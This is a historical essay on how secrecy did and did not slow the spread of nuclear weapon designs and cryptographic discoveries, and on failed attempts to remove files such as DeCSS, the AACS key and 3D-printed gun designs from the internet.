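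Spies also supplied much of what the journals withheld. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists still had to check everything because they could not be sure it was reliable, and the head of the secret police feared that some of the earlier material from Britain was planted. Kovalchuk and colleagues estimate that intelligence saved about a year. That estimate may be low, because they work at the institute that grew out of the Soviet bomb laboratory, and Russian scientists and intelligence services have quarrelled bitterly over who deserves the credit.

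### Secret by law

After Hiroshima, everyone knew that an atomic bomb could work. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government issued a technical history of the bomb project, the Smyth Report, which Soviet specialists studied closely. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes how young physicists in Pennsylvania then held seminars on reactors and bombs, using the report and prewar papers. None was an expert in these topics, and the exercise was meant to show that they did not need to be. According to CERN Courier, scientists from the wartime project had also warned that the ideas could not be kept secret and that many nations could make bombs if they had the nuclear material.

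One American plan followed this reasoning and proposed international control of the materials themselves. Congress chose to control information as well. Alex Wellerstein's *Liminal 1946* (2013) traces the legal category of "restricted data" to changes that a committee made in April 1946 to the bill that became the Atomic Energy Act. The category covers information on the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons and on the production of their fuel. Such information is secret from the moment somebody conceives it until the government releases it, even if no official has marked it and the person who thought of it does not work for the government. This rule, later called the "born secret" doctrine, treats an independent rediscovery in the same way as a leak.

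### The Nth Country Experiment

American analysts used the term "Nth country problem" for the possibility that an unknown number of further states would build nuclear weapons. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California tested how much protection the secrecy gave by asking physicists with no background in nuclear weapons to design one from open sources. The National Security Archive (2025), a private research group that publishes declassified documents, has collected what the government has released about the experiment.

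The first two participants, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. They could read anything unclassified and use the laboratory's computers, but they had to avoid all contact with secret material. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, because its members might give something away with "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". Any weapon design they produced would be secret by law, so the laboratory gave them security clearances to cover their own work.

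Livermore had planned for the work to take one year, but it took about three, part-time, and the final draft report of December 1966 put the effort at three person-years. By then the design was detailed enough for a machine shop to work from. After a "hypothetical test" in April 1967, Dobson and Selden toured government agencies to brief officials. They didn't learn whether they had succeeded until after their last briefing at Livermore. As Dobson remembered it, James Frank, a veteran designer at the laboratory, told them that the weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. The experiment's official conclusion was that a government with limited resources could design a credible weapon.

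The participants passed over a quicker approach, partly because a harder one interested them more. Two reviewers at the laboratory criticised this choice. They thought a real government might care less about an interesting problem and more about quick results, which suggests that a design need not have taken three years.

Other features of the experiment made success easier. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, because these three ranked in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in physics. They also worked inside a weapons laboratory, and their report listed "possible security leak[s]" that they had noticed there and in the open literature. Above all, they knew that a bomb could be built, unlike the scientists of wartime Los Alamos, so the experiment measured rediscovery with the help of hints.

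Nobody built the device, so the exercise could not show whether a small country could have manufactured it. Frank thought that even stolen blueprints would convey only some basic facts, since much of the necessary skill comes from practice and working alongside experienced people. The participants also did not have to obtain any plutonium. The report estimated that the plants would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run, and need a staff of several hundred. The result applied only to fission weapons, because the participants saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing.

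Their design would qualify for classification under Arvin Quist's rule of thumb, since it took three person-years and his threshold is about one. The government also thought the design should be protected. Its reviewers have removed the physicists' list of consulted publications from the released report, although every item on it was public.

### Five routes to the hydrogen bomb

Hydrogen bombs, which get much of their energy from fusing light atoms, offer a better natural experiment because five states developed them under different conditions. The dates depend on which test counts as a country's first. Pierre Billaud, who directed a French weapons laboratory, dates the Soviet bomb to August 1953, but that bomb used a more limited design than the American one of 1952. He dates Britain's to May 1957, while *Britain's thermonuclear bluff*, in the London Review of Books, argues that one device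 from that year's tests was very probably a large fission bomb. Westerners usually date China's to June 1967, but Zhang (2024), in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*, reports that many Chinese experts count a smaller test six months earlier, which proved the principle. The table uses each country's first successful test of the full principle.

| State | First fission test | First hydrogen bomb test | Time between | Help from outside |
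|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 3 months | None from earlier tests |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6 years 3 months | Spy reports on early American ideas; American tests |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5 years 1 month | Wartime work at Los Alamos; American and Soviet tests |
| China | October 1964 | December 1966 | 2 years 2 months | Soviet aid with fission; possibly a Soviet design; others' tests |
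| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months | Others' tests; a foreign tip in 1967 |

Espionage did less for the Soviet hydrogen bomb than Americans feared. *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (Holloway, 1996) draws on German Goncharov, a Russian weapons scientist who had access to closed archives. Fuchs's reports prompted the first Soviet interest in the weapon, but they described an early American design that did not work, and Soviet scientists worked on it until early 1954. The American physicist Hans Bethe had predicted in 1952 that Fuchs's information would lead to such a failure. Fuchs had also passed on an idea that later proved central, but the Americans grasped its importance only in 1951 and the Soviets only in 1954. The Soviet bomb of 1953 was an original design, and Goncharov finds that its makers learned nothing technically useful from the American test of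 1952, although the test did make them hurry.

Soviet scientists discovered the working principle about three years after American scientists did, so three years is a fair estimate of how long independent rediscovery took a strong rival. Their work was not wholly independent, since they had the stolen fragment and knew that a large American programme existed.

China had more help with fission bombs than with hydrogen bombs. In 1958, according to the Nuclear Museum, a Soviet delegation came to Beijing to explain how a nuclear weapon is made. A year later the Soviet Union withdrew its promise of a model bomb, and China continued alone. The minister in charge had already asked a Soviet expert how a hydrogen bomb differed from a fission bomb and got no satisfactory answer. Chinese scientists later borrowed every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945 from a Beijing library and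 searched them for clues. They found one sentence, which credited the hydrogen bomb to a "brilliant idea" of the physicist Edward Teller without saying what the idea was.

Zhang concludes that China succeeded without foreign help, but there are two reasons for some doubt. The scientists started from a Soviet design that turned out to be a dead end, and nobody knows how they got it. Some accounts also say that a senior Chinese physicist met Fuchs in East Germany in 1959 and may have heard his thoughts on the subject.

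France was slowest. Its scientists knew that hydrogen bombs worked, what fuel they used, and roughly how large and powerful the American ones in Europe were, but Billaud writes that this information was so cryptic that they did not know what to do with it. The defence ministry also refused to pay for the research until 1966, when President de Gaulle, alarmed that China might get there first, demanded a test by 1968. A French physicist, Michel Carayol, then found a workable scheme alone, but the people in charge saw its value only after a British weapons scientist passed on a tip in 1967. Quist's advice to avoid confirming what a rival has probably worked out fits this case, because the French already had the answer but lacked the confidence to act on it.

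The intervals reflect how hard each government tried as well as how hard the problem was. If only knowing that the weapon was possible mattered, each state should have been faster than the one before. This held for the first four states but not for France. China was fast in large part because its leaders made the hydrogen bomb a political priority. They wanted one from early on, and moved the full-scale test forward when they guessed that France might test in 1967.

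### The Progressive case

In 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing the principle that those five states had discovered. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no security clearance, had pieced together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works from public documents, interviews and tours of weapons plants. He wanted to show that secrecy was stifling public debate about the weapons. When the magazine sent the government a copy of his article to check, officials replied that it contained restricted data, and the government went to court.

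The government argued that even public facts could become secret when someone combined them. The magazine replied that the information was already available and that the Constitution protected its right to print it. In March Judge Robert Warren issued an order blocking publication. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized nation avoid failed approaches and move faster. His concern was reasonable, because the Soviet and French programmes had spent years on approaches that failed.

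The order did not bind anyone else. In May a researcher found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the public library at Los Alamos. Officials had declassified it by mistake, but Warren kept his order in place. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California who followed the case, wrote his own account of the hydrogen bomb in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. A Madison newspaper printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in its November issue.

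Hansen might never have written the letter if the government had not sued. The lawsuit showed that a small magazine had got something important right, and it drew far more attention to the subject than the article alone would have done. The appeals court dismissed the case without ruling on the born secret doctrine, so the doctrine remains law, and no higher court has decided whether the government may use it against a private citizen who works from public sources.

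### How much secrecy slowed the spread

Secrecy did not stop nuclear weapon designs from spreading. Spies took a fission bomb design from Los Alamos, novices produced another from library sources, five states developed the hydrogen bomb, and a journalist worked out its principle. But a state needs more than a design to build a weapon. The Soviet Union had Fuchs's description in June 1945 and did not test a bomb until August 1949. First it had to find and mine uranium, make large quantities of very pure graphite and build a reactor, which began producing plutonium only in 1948. During those years, getting these materials delayed the programme more than any gap in knowledge did.

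The same evidence is a reason not to give secrecy much credit. If producing the nuclear material is what limits how fast a state can build a bomb, hiding the design from a large state delays it little, perhaps by the year that spying is supposed to have saved the Soviet Union. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but today there are only nine. Secrecy may have helped keep the number low, but so did the cost of the production plants, American promises to defend allies, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and nobody has separated their effects.

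Secrecy made a clearer difference to the hydrogen bomb, where the obstacle was a missing idea. France had plants, computers and able physicists, but a tip hastened its first hydrogen bomb test. The delay was still only a matter of years, and it depended on the French government being slow to ask for the weapon.

A group weaker than a state would face both barriers at once, because it could not spend years correcting its mistakes or run its own reactor. Decades after the Livermore experiment, Selden said that terrorists could build a nuclear weapon if they were "really technically savvy and have a lot of resources". Missing details that hardly delayed the Soviet Union might stop a weaker group altogether, especially if governments also keep it from getting plutonium or enriched uranium.

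## Secret cryptography that outsiders found again, 1970 to the 1990s

Governments that want to control cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, have little to rely on besides secrecy. Anyone who learns a new encryption method can use it with an ordinary computer, whereas a country that learns how a nuclear bomb works still needs plutonium to build one. From 1970 onwards, researchers at intelligence agencies and at IBM made several important discoveries in secret, and outsiders later made the same ones. Both sides eventually released their papers, so we can date each discovery and measure how much later the outsiders made it.

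In ordinary encryption the sender and receiver use the same secret key, which one must deliver safely to the other beforehand. A thousand people who all wanted to write to each other privately would need 499,500 keys, one for each pair. Public-key encryption makes these deliveries unnecessary. Each person has two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. The keys depend on a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to undo, such as multiplying two large prime numbers.

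### Non-secret encryption at GCHQ

In the 1960s, when James Ellis worked for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, the armed forces were struggling to manage huge numbers of encryption keys. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone thought secure communication obviously needed a shared secret, so nobody had a reason to look for an alternative. He then came across a wartime telephone company report whose unknown author proposed that the receiver add noise to the line to mask the speaker's voice, then subtract the noise. The receiver needed no secret in advance because he took part in the encryption. One night in bed, Ellis wondered whether written messages could work the same way, and within minutes he proved that they could in principle. He circulated the proof inside the agency in January 1970 and called the idea non-secret encryption.

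The proof relied on impossibly large tables, and Ellis left the search for a practical method to better mathematicians. Clifford Cocks found one, based on multiplying primes, in November 1973. Malcolm Williamson soon found another, and later a simpler scheme by which two people can agree on a key. Both people start from the same public number. Each raises it to a secret power, divides the result by a second public number and sends the other the remainder. Each then raises the number they receive to their own secret power, divides by the second public number again and keeps the remainder. They end up with the same number because the order of the powers makes no difference. An eavesdropper would have to work back from a remainder to a secret power.

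Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford presented the idea of public-key encryption at a conference in June 1976, but without a practical method. According to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, a history for the US National Security Agency (NSA), Ellis judged in a secret paper that July that the two had little idea how to find one. Diffie and Hellman had a method within about a month and published it in November. It was almost identical to Williamson's simpler scheme.

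Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT followed in April 1977 with the method now known as RSA, which includes Cocks's as a special case. Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, but the method can be shown with the primes 3 and 11. The public key could be their product, 33, and the exponent 3. A sender encrypts the message 4 by cubing it, which gives 64, and taking the remainder after division by 33, which is 31. The receiver knows the primes and can work out a matching private exponent, 7. Raising 31 to the seventh power and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message.

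The agencies made little use of their lead. At the end of the 1970s, NSA specialists, who had studied the British idea for years, still doubted that it was practical. GCHQ did not disclose that it had been first until December 1997, a month after Ellis died. When Diffie visited Ellis in 1982 and asked how he had invented the method, Ellis replied that Diffie had invented it. *Going to war over prime numbers*, in Times Higher Education, reports that Diffie later accepted GCHQ's claim to a parallel invention.

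### Sixteen years for a code-breaking method

In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) for civilian use. IBM had designed it with advice from the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own. The government published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design, which would have revealed a powerful way of breaking codes, now called differential cryptanalysis. The design team knew the method by 1974. Coppersmith, who had been on the team, explained the reasons for the design in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994).

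In differential cryptanalysis, an attacker gets the target machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. In each of its 16 rounds, DES combines each message with the secret key by an operation that preserves the difference between the two messages, whatever the key. It then passes the result through eight lookup tables, which produce some differences far more often than others. If the attacker finds a pair whose difference probably followed the expected path through all the rounds, that pair reveals part of the key.

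IBM's team chose tables in which no difference would lead to any one result more than a quarter of the time. They also arranged the connections so that any path of differences would involve at least 1.6 tables per round on average. An attacker has to get through 12 rounds, so a path would involve at least about 19 tables. If the tables behave independently, the best path has at most a 1 in 4^19 chance of occurring, or about 1 in 275 billion. The best version of this attack that outsiders had published by 1994 needed the target to encrypt about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

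In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas to break a version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without explaining it. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. Biham and Shamir used it to break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer (*Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, 19 July 1990).

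| Finding | In secret | In the open | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| A method based on multiplying primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Agreeing on a key by exchanging powers | Williamson, between 1974 and August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months to 2 years 10 months |
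| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Murphy, then Biham and Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years |

Williamson's gap is uncertain because he wrote up the simpler scheme long after he thought of it. Ellis's gap also depends on what counts as the same finding. In 1974 Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, proposed a less efficient way for strangers to agree on a key, though it did not appear in print until 1978. If his proposal counts, Ellis's gap shrinks to under five years.

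Differential cryptanalysis may have stayed secret longer partly because few people were looking for it. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, estimates that the whole field of cryptography had a few dozen researchers and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. There was also less demand for it, since banks and computer companies needed a way to share keys, but almost nobody outside government needed a new way to break codes. The small number of researchers cannot be the whole explanation, though, because many people had tried to break DES.

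Outsiders also had no hint about differential cryptanalysis comparable to the one they had about public-key encryption. The conference paper of June 1976 alerted everyone in the field to public-key encryption, and RSA followed within ten months. At GCHQ, where few people knew of Ellis's proof, the same step took three years and ten months. The DES tables did contain a clue to differential cryptanalysis, because IBM had chosen them to resist it, and outsiders worked out several of the design rules by studying them. But IBM's precautions probably also helped to hide the method, because it worked badly on DES, the cipher that outsiders studied most. Den Boer made his progress on FEAL, which had no such protection.

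Because the design rules were secret, many people suspected that the NSA had planted a hidden weakness in DES. Coppersmith wrote his article partly to show that those rules had made DES stronger. The critics were right about the key length, however. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who spoke to people on both sides of the dispute, the NSA had pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each lost bit halves the number of possible keys, so the compromise made trying them all 256 times easier.

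### Attempts to control open research

In July 1977 a member named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Diffie and Hellman's November article. He warned that publishing such work could break the law on arms exports, which covered cryptography with military uses. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* found out that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had written on his own initiative.

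To avoid trouble, Hellman had already asked NSA staff which topics to stay away from, but they would not tell him. Any list of forbidden topics would have pointed to the agency's secrets. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but warned Hellman that if a court found him guilty, "we can't go to jail for you". The IEEE went ahead with a symposium that October. Hellman presented the work of Merkle and another student, Steve Pohlig, while they stood on the stage, because a professor could withstand a long court case more easily than a student. The government took no action. By then *Scientific American* had described RSA, and 7,000 readers had written to MIT for the technical report.

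The government had firmer legal authority over patents. Patent examiners screened every application against lists of sensitive technologies, and a defence agency could then have an invention kept secret. Disclosing it could bring a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The Patent Office received 107,409 applications in the 1979 financial year, passed 4,829 to the agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1981). All but 43 of the orders covered applications already marked as classified.

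In 1978 the government imposed two such orders on inventors who had no connection with secret work. One went to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device, and the other to engineers in Seattle who had built a voice scrambler for citizens' band and marine radio. Reason's *Data Privacy* reports that the engineers received no explanation. According to the NSA's own account, quoted by readers of Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), two of the agency's directorates opposed the scrambler order, and one official argued that similar technology was so widely known that it was "too late to try to close the door". The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, chose to "err on the side of national security". After public protests the government lifted Davida's order in June and the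 engineers' in October. A patent order could not restrain someone who found the same thing and simply published it.

Inman had taken over the agency on the day Meyer wrote his letter. He first sought a law like the one for atomic energy, under which weapons information is "born secret", but Congress and the Carter administration were moving towards fewer controls on trade. He also talked to academics in California, and in 1979 he appealed to researchers in public, arguing that unrestricted publication could damage both the interception of foreign messages and the protection of American ones.

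The NSA also reviewed research proposals for the National Science Foundation, which funded much of the academic work. The NSA had approved the grant that Rivest used for RSA because, according to an internal history, the proposal was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat". Reviewers could not recognise a discovery that the applicant had not yet made. In 1980 Inman objected to new proposals from Rivest and Adleman. The foundation funded both anyway, but required Adleman to hold back possibly secret results for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. MIT objected to the wording of that rule and negotiated different terms for Rivest.

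Inman's appeal led to a study group under the American Council on Education, with nine members from professional societies, universities and the NSA. Wallerstein reports that the group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was needed. In 1981 it proposed that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to journals. The agency would suggest changes or delays and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, three of them appointed by the president's science adviser, and could ignore the committee's conclusion.

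Only Davida voted against the plan for voluntary review, fearing that it would become compulsory. The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research*, written in June 1981, objected that the physicists of 1940 had censored themselves with war approaching, while cryptographers faced no such emergency.

The NSA reviewed about 46 papers in the early period and raised concerns about two, which it resolved with their authors. *Regulating Contested Reality*, in Technology's Stories, gives a lower count of 25 by 1982. The NSA still feared that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through, because journals received each paper at the same time as the agency did. The scheme lasted about ten years. It suited a small field whose members mostly knew each other, and Inman recalled that it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. In 2026, weaknesses that two AI companies found in encryption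 led to new proposals for control.

Export controls lasted longer because they did not depend on hiding ideas. A company needed a licence to sell strong encryption abroad, and in the 1990s the government generally allowed the export of mass-market software only with 40-bit keys. An attacker could try every 40-bit key about 65,000 times faster than every DES key. Companies complied, but they had to weaken their products for everyone or make a separate version for foreigners. According to Banisar's *Stopping Science*, the Justice Department and the FBI joined the NSA in defending restrictions.

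According to Reason's *Confronting a Crisis*, by October 1993 even William Perry, the deputy secretary of defence, said that the government could not control computers sold in ordinary shops. In 1996 a National Research Council panel concluded in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* that arms-export rules could not meet an information society's need for security. At the end of that year the government took commercial encryption off the munitions list. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export most retail encryption products after a single review.

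### What the NSA feared and what happened

Wallerstein lists three serious reasons for the NSA to want cryptographic research kept quiet. Foreign governments might adopt codes that the agency could not break, they might learn that their existing codes were weak, and published research might expose weaknesses in American codes. Weaknesses in American codes would have been hard to fix because equipment stayed in use for decades. Some equipment still in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing machines to last until 2030. Three to six years of secrecy would have been too short to protect them.

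Every extra year in which a foreign government used a weak code was useful for interception, so secrecy helped even if it did not last until a defence was ready. Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician, wrote in 1979 that the most certain hardship would be "the growing awareness and education of the world at large".

The harm appears to have been smaller than the NSA expected. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that people took up the new methods slowly and that "there was no demand" outside governments. Bomgardner writes that the NSA still carried out its mission successfully, often with help from academics. Both are agency insiders and know things that critics don't, but any lost source of intelligence would probably still be secret. Low demand may also explain the small harm better than the controls do.

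Open research had a large and visible benefit. Hellman argued in 1977 that businesses and private citizens would need strong encryption as computers took over their records, and that the lack of it would itself threaten national security. A 1981 report for NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, also stated that soldiers and diplomats were no longer the only people who had an important need for encryption. The methods that Diffie, Hellman and the MIT group published went on to protect online banking and shopping. GCHQ had the same methods earlier but did not release its papers until 1997, when online commerce was already under way. Outsiders also tested each other's ideas. In 1977 Merkle and Hellman published a different public-key scheme, which nobody at GCHQ had anticipated, and it turned out to be weak.

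Inman eventually came to accept much of this view. After foreign spies stole designs for the F-35 fighter, he said that if he were deciding again, he would ask how soon researchers could make strong encryption available to companies. Hellman had been right about the need for it, but he was troubled by how he had decided to publish. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that he had been influenced by his ego and the prospect of having an impact. That his decision turned out well is therefore weak evidence that researchers in his position can judge such risks well.

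### What the gaps measure

Four gaps are too few to establish a rediscovery rate. If two secrets have the same constant rate of rediscovery, the chance that one lasts at least r times as long as the other is 2/(1 + r). Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret about 2.5 times as long as the idea of public-key encryption, and a ratio at least that large would occur by chance 57% of the time. The explanations based on searchers, hints and demand are plausible, but the dates do not prove them.

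The sample is also biased. Ellis wrote that agencies normally reveal such secrets only when further secrecy would bring no benefit, and rediscovery by outsiders is an obvious reason for that benefit to end. Methods that outsiders haven't found are more likely to stay classified, so they have no gap to measure. The public dates may also be wrong. Interhack's *National Security Action Memorandum 160* presents a censored White House paper on locks for nuclear weapons as evidence that the NSA had public-key encryption in the 1960s. If it did, the first gap was about ten years instead of six, but the White House paper is only suggestive.

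Each gap is measured to the date of publication. A Soviet code-breaker who found differential cryptanalysis in 1980 would have had good reason to keep it secret, so the Americans had the method to themselves for at most 16 years.

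## Files that authorities tried to remove from the internet

Governments and companies sometimes try to withdraw information that people have already downloaded. Film studios tried to remove a program for copying DVDs and later a number that unlocked high-definition discs, and the US government tried to remove files for printing a gun. All three are still online, although the attempts had some effect.

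### A program for copying DVDs

When film studios began selling DVDs in 1997, they encrypted the films with a system called CSS. Makers of DVD players received the keys under licence and had to keep them confidential. In 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online reverse-engineered a licensed software player and extracted the keys. He used the keys to write DeCSS, a program that makes unencrypted copies of films on DVD, and posted it on his website.

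Within months hundreds of other websites had copies. The studios sent many of them letters demanding removal, with "only partial success", according to the Second Circuit's opinion in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (2001). In January 2000 the studios sued Corley, who ran a magazine and website for hackers, and Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered him to stop posting the program. Corley obeyed, but he urged readers to put copies on their own sites, a practice called mirroring, and published a list of links to those sites. By July the list had nearly 500 entries.

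Corley argued that a further order would be futile because DeCSS was already all over the internet. Kaplan admitted this troubled him, but he thought accepting the argument would reward anyone who got others to spread a file before the court could act. He reasoned that a person who sets fire to a pasture cannot excuse himself by pointing to another fire heading towards it. In August he permanently banned Corley from posting the program or knowingly linking to it.

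The appeals court upheld the ban in November 2001. It agreed that the constitutional right to free speech protects code, because programmers can use it to express ideas to each other. But it ruled that Congress could restrict DeCSS because the program also makes a computer decrypt films. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits distributing tools made to get around copy protection, regardless of how many other people distribute them.

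A parallel case in California relied on trade secret law, under which the number of copies matters a great deal. The body that licenses CSS sued Andrew Bunner, a programmer who had also posted DeCSS. The trial court barred him from posting it but refused to ban links, according to Stanford CIS's *Free Speech Challenge to Trade Secret Injunction Rejected in California DeCSS Case* (2003). The state's supreme court ruled that free speech did not prevent an order against posting if the facts justified one. In February 2004 the California Court of Appeal (2004) decided that they did not, because DeCSS had spread too widely to count as a trade secret, as the Los Angeles Times' *Court Says Net-Spread DVD Code Isn’t Trade Secret* (2004) reported. The licensing body had dropped its case a month earlier and asked the court not to rule, but Bunner wanted a decision and the court issued one, according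 to *DVD Copy Control Ass'n v. Bunner*.

A Norwegian court cleared Johansen of piracy charges in January 2003 (PBS, 2003). The United States still bans distributing tools like DeCSS, but anyone can find it or use a free video player that opens DVDs without a licence.

Deleting every copy of DeCSS would not have protected the films for long. CSS used the weak 40-bit keys that American export rules then allowed, and a few other decryption programs had appeared by the time of Corley's trial. The studios also could not easily replace CSS, because a new system might have made millions of existing players useless.

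### A number that unlocked discs

The next generation of discs, HD DVD and Blu-ray, used a newer system called AACS, whose designers had planned for leaks. In February 2007 a member of an online forum found a key that unlocked the discs then on sale. The key was a number short enough to copy by hand.

In April the body that licenses AACS began sending letters demanding the number's removal. On 1 May the news-sharing site Digg deleted posts that contained the number, and angry users reposted it until it filled the front page. That evening Kevin Rose, one of Digg's founders, announced that the site would stop deleting it. A Google search for the number found fewer than 10,000 pages on the afternoon of 1 May and about 300,000 the next day. People printed the number on T-shirts, and one man set it to music.

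No court ruled on whether people could publish the number. The licensing body instead used a different key for discs released from late May. Outsiders published the new key within days, and the two sides have repeated this many times since. The 2007 number is still easy to find but opens only early discs. Replacing the key therefore did more than the letters had, but it protected each new set of discs only briefly.

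### The printable gun

On 5 May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, released files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that people can make with a 3D printer. Three days later the State Department demanded in a letter that Wilson take down the Liberator files and those for nine gun components. *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited* explains that the department thought sharing the files publicly might export technical data about weapons without permission. The Digital Media Law Project noted that the letter was phrased as a request, but expected penalties if Wilson ignored it.

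Wilson removed the files the next day, after people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times. According to Smithsonian Magazine, he told Forbes that removing all such data from public access "might be an impossible standard". *Blueprints for 3D handgun take refuge in Pirate Bay* (Macpherson, 2013) reports that copies were on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, by 10 May. The site said that in almost ten years it had never removed anything because of outside pressure. TCT Magazine found about 3,000 people sharing the files through such sites, which was only 3% of the number of downloads, but one person sharing them would have been enough to keep them available.

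Defense Distributed later sued the State Department, which settled in 2018 and allowed it to publish the files again. A Seattle judge then issued a temporary order against publication, and gun-rights activists immediately began distributing them from another website (Fortune, 2018).

In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed if it kept publishing the files for the state's residents. The company took them off its website and, from August to November, mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. New Jersey then made it a crime to give anyone in the state digital instructions that can program a printer to make a gun, unless the recipient is a licensed or registered gun maker. Defense Distributed put its files back online in 2020, but it now screens visitors and refuses people outside the United States and anyone in New Jersey without a federal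 firearms licence.

The company also challenged the New Jersey law as a restriction on free speech and lost in February 2026. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) rejected the argument that all computer code counts as speech. An earlier court had compared code to a musical score, which communicates ideas even though few people can read it. Krause replied that a score, unlike code, has no purely functional use. In her view, whether the constitution covers a piece of code depends on facts such as who is communicating with whom, and why. Citing the legal scholar Orin Kerr, she added that nobody has a right to rob a bank, even though it might be an excellent way to teach someone how to rob one.

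Krause did not decide whether gun files can be speech, because Defense Distributed had described its files too vaguely and had turned down a chance to give more detail. *Is Code Protected Speech? (2026)* calls the ruling both a new test and a new obstacle. In August Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that federal appeals courts now disagree about when code counts as speech. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, and as of 2 December the Supreme Court had not decided whether to take the case, according to its docket for *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026).

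### Why copies survive

In the DeCSS case, Kaplan compared two kinds of epidemic. Closing a poisoned well ends the outbreak it caused, but finding the first patient does little to stop a disease that spreads from person to person. Book piracy used to resemble the first kind, because it needed a printing press that the police could find and shut down. A file spreads like the second, because everyone who receives a copy can make more copies, all as good as the original.

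The number of copies matters more than how obedient most of their owners are. As in other cases of the unilateralist's curse, a single owner who refuses to delete the file can keep it available. Suppose 500 websites hold a file and each has a 99% chance of obeying an order to delete it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them delete it is about 0.7% (0.99^500). With only five websites, it is about 95%.

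Some of the websites are outside the court's reach. Kaplan saw this as the main reason to ban links, since he could stop an American site from directing readers to foreign sites that he could not close. Courts can still influence companies within their jurisdiction that want to operate lawfully. Defense Distributed's screening changed its behaviour in New Jersey for this reason, but The Pirate Bay had no such concern.

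An order to remove a file can also make more people want a copy. Digg's users reposted the AACS number mainly because someone had tried to delete it, and most of them probably had no use for it. Their protest also preserved the number, since each post added another copy.

### Does suppression always backfire?

In 2005 the writer Mike Masnick coined the term "Streisand effect" for cases where an attempt to suppress information draws more attention to it. The term refers to the singer Barbra Streisand, who in 2003 sued a photographer whose online survey of the California coast included a picture of her house. Before the lawsuit, the picture had been downloaded only six times, twice by her lawyers. More than 420,000 people visited the website in the following month. She lost the case.

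Examples like this cannot show how often suppression backfires, because successful suppression rarely becomes famous. If 1,000 people quietly persuade a website to delete something and ten others cause an uproar by trying, the public will hear mostly about the ten. Two studies of censorship in China provide better evidence, though their results seem to conflict at first.

William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, studied what happened after China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. They tracked people who had been posting from mainland China, as well as activity on sites that were already blocked. About half of the Instagram users stopped using it, but many others obtained virtual private networks (VPNs), which get around the block by sending traffic through another country. A VPN opens every blocked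 site, so users who had wanted only to share photographs could also read banned news. New Chinese users joined Twitter and Facebook, followed political activists and looked at blocked Wikipedia pages on politics.

The protests may also have increased interest in political news, so the block may not explain all of this reading. But the block clearly gave people a reason to get a VPN, because it took away something they used every day. It also kept the other half of Instagram's users off the site, at least at first, so a government that only wanted to limit who saw the photographs might have considered it a success.

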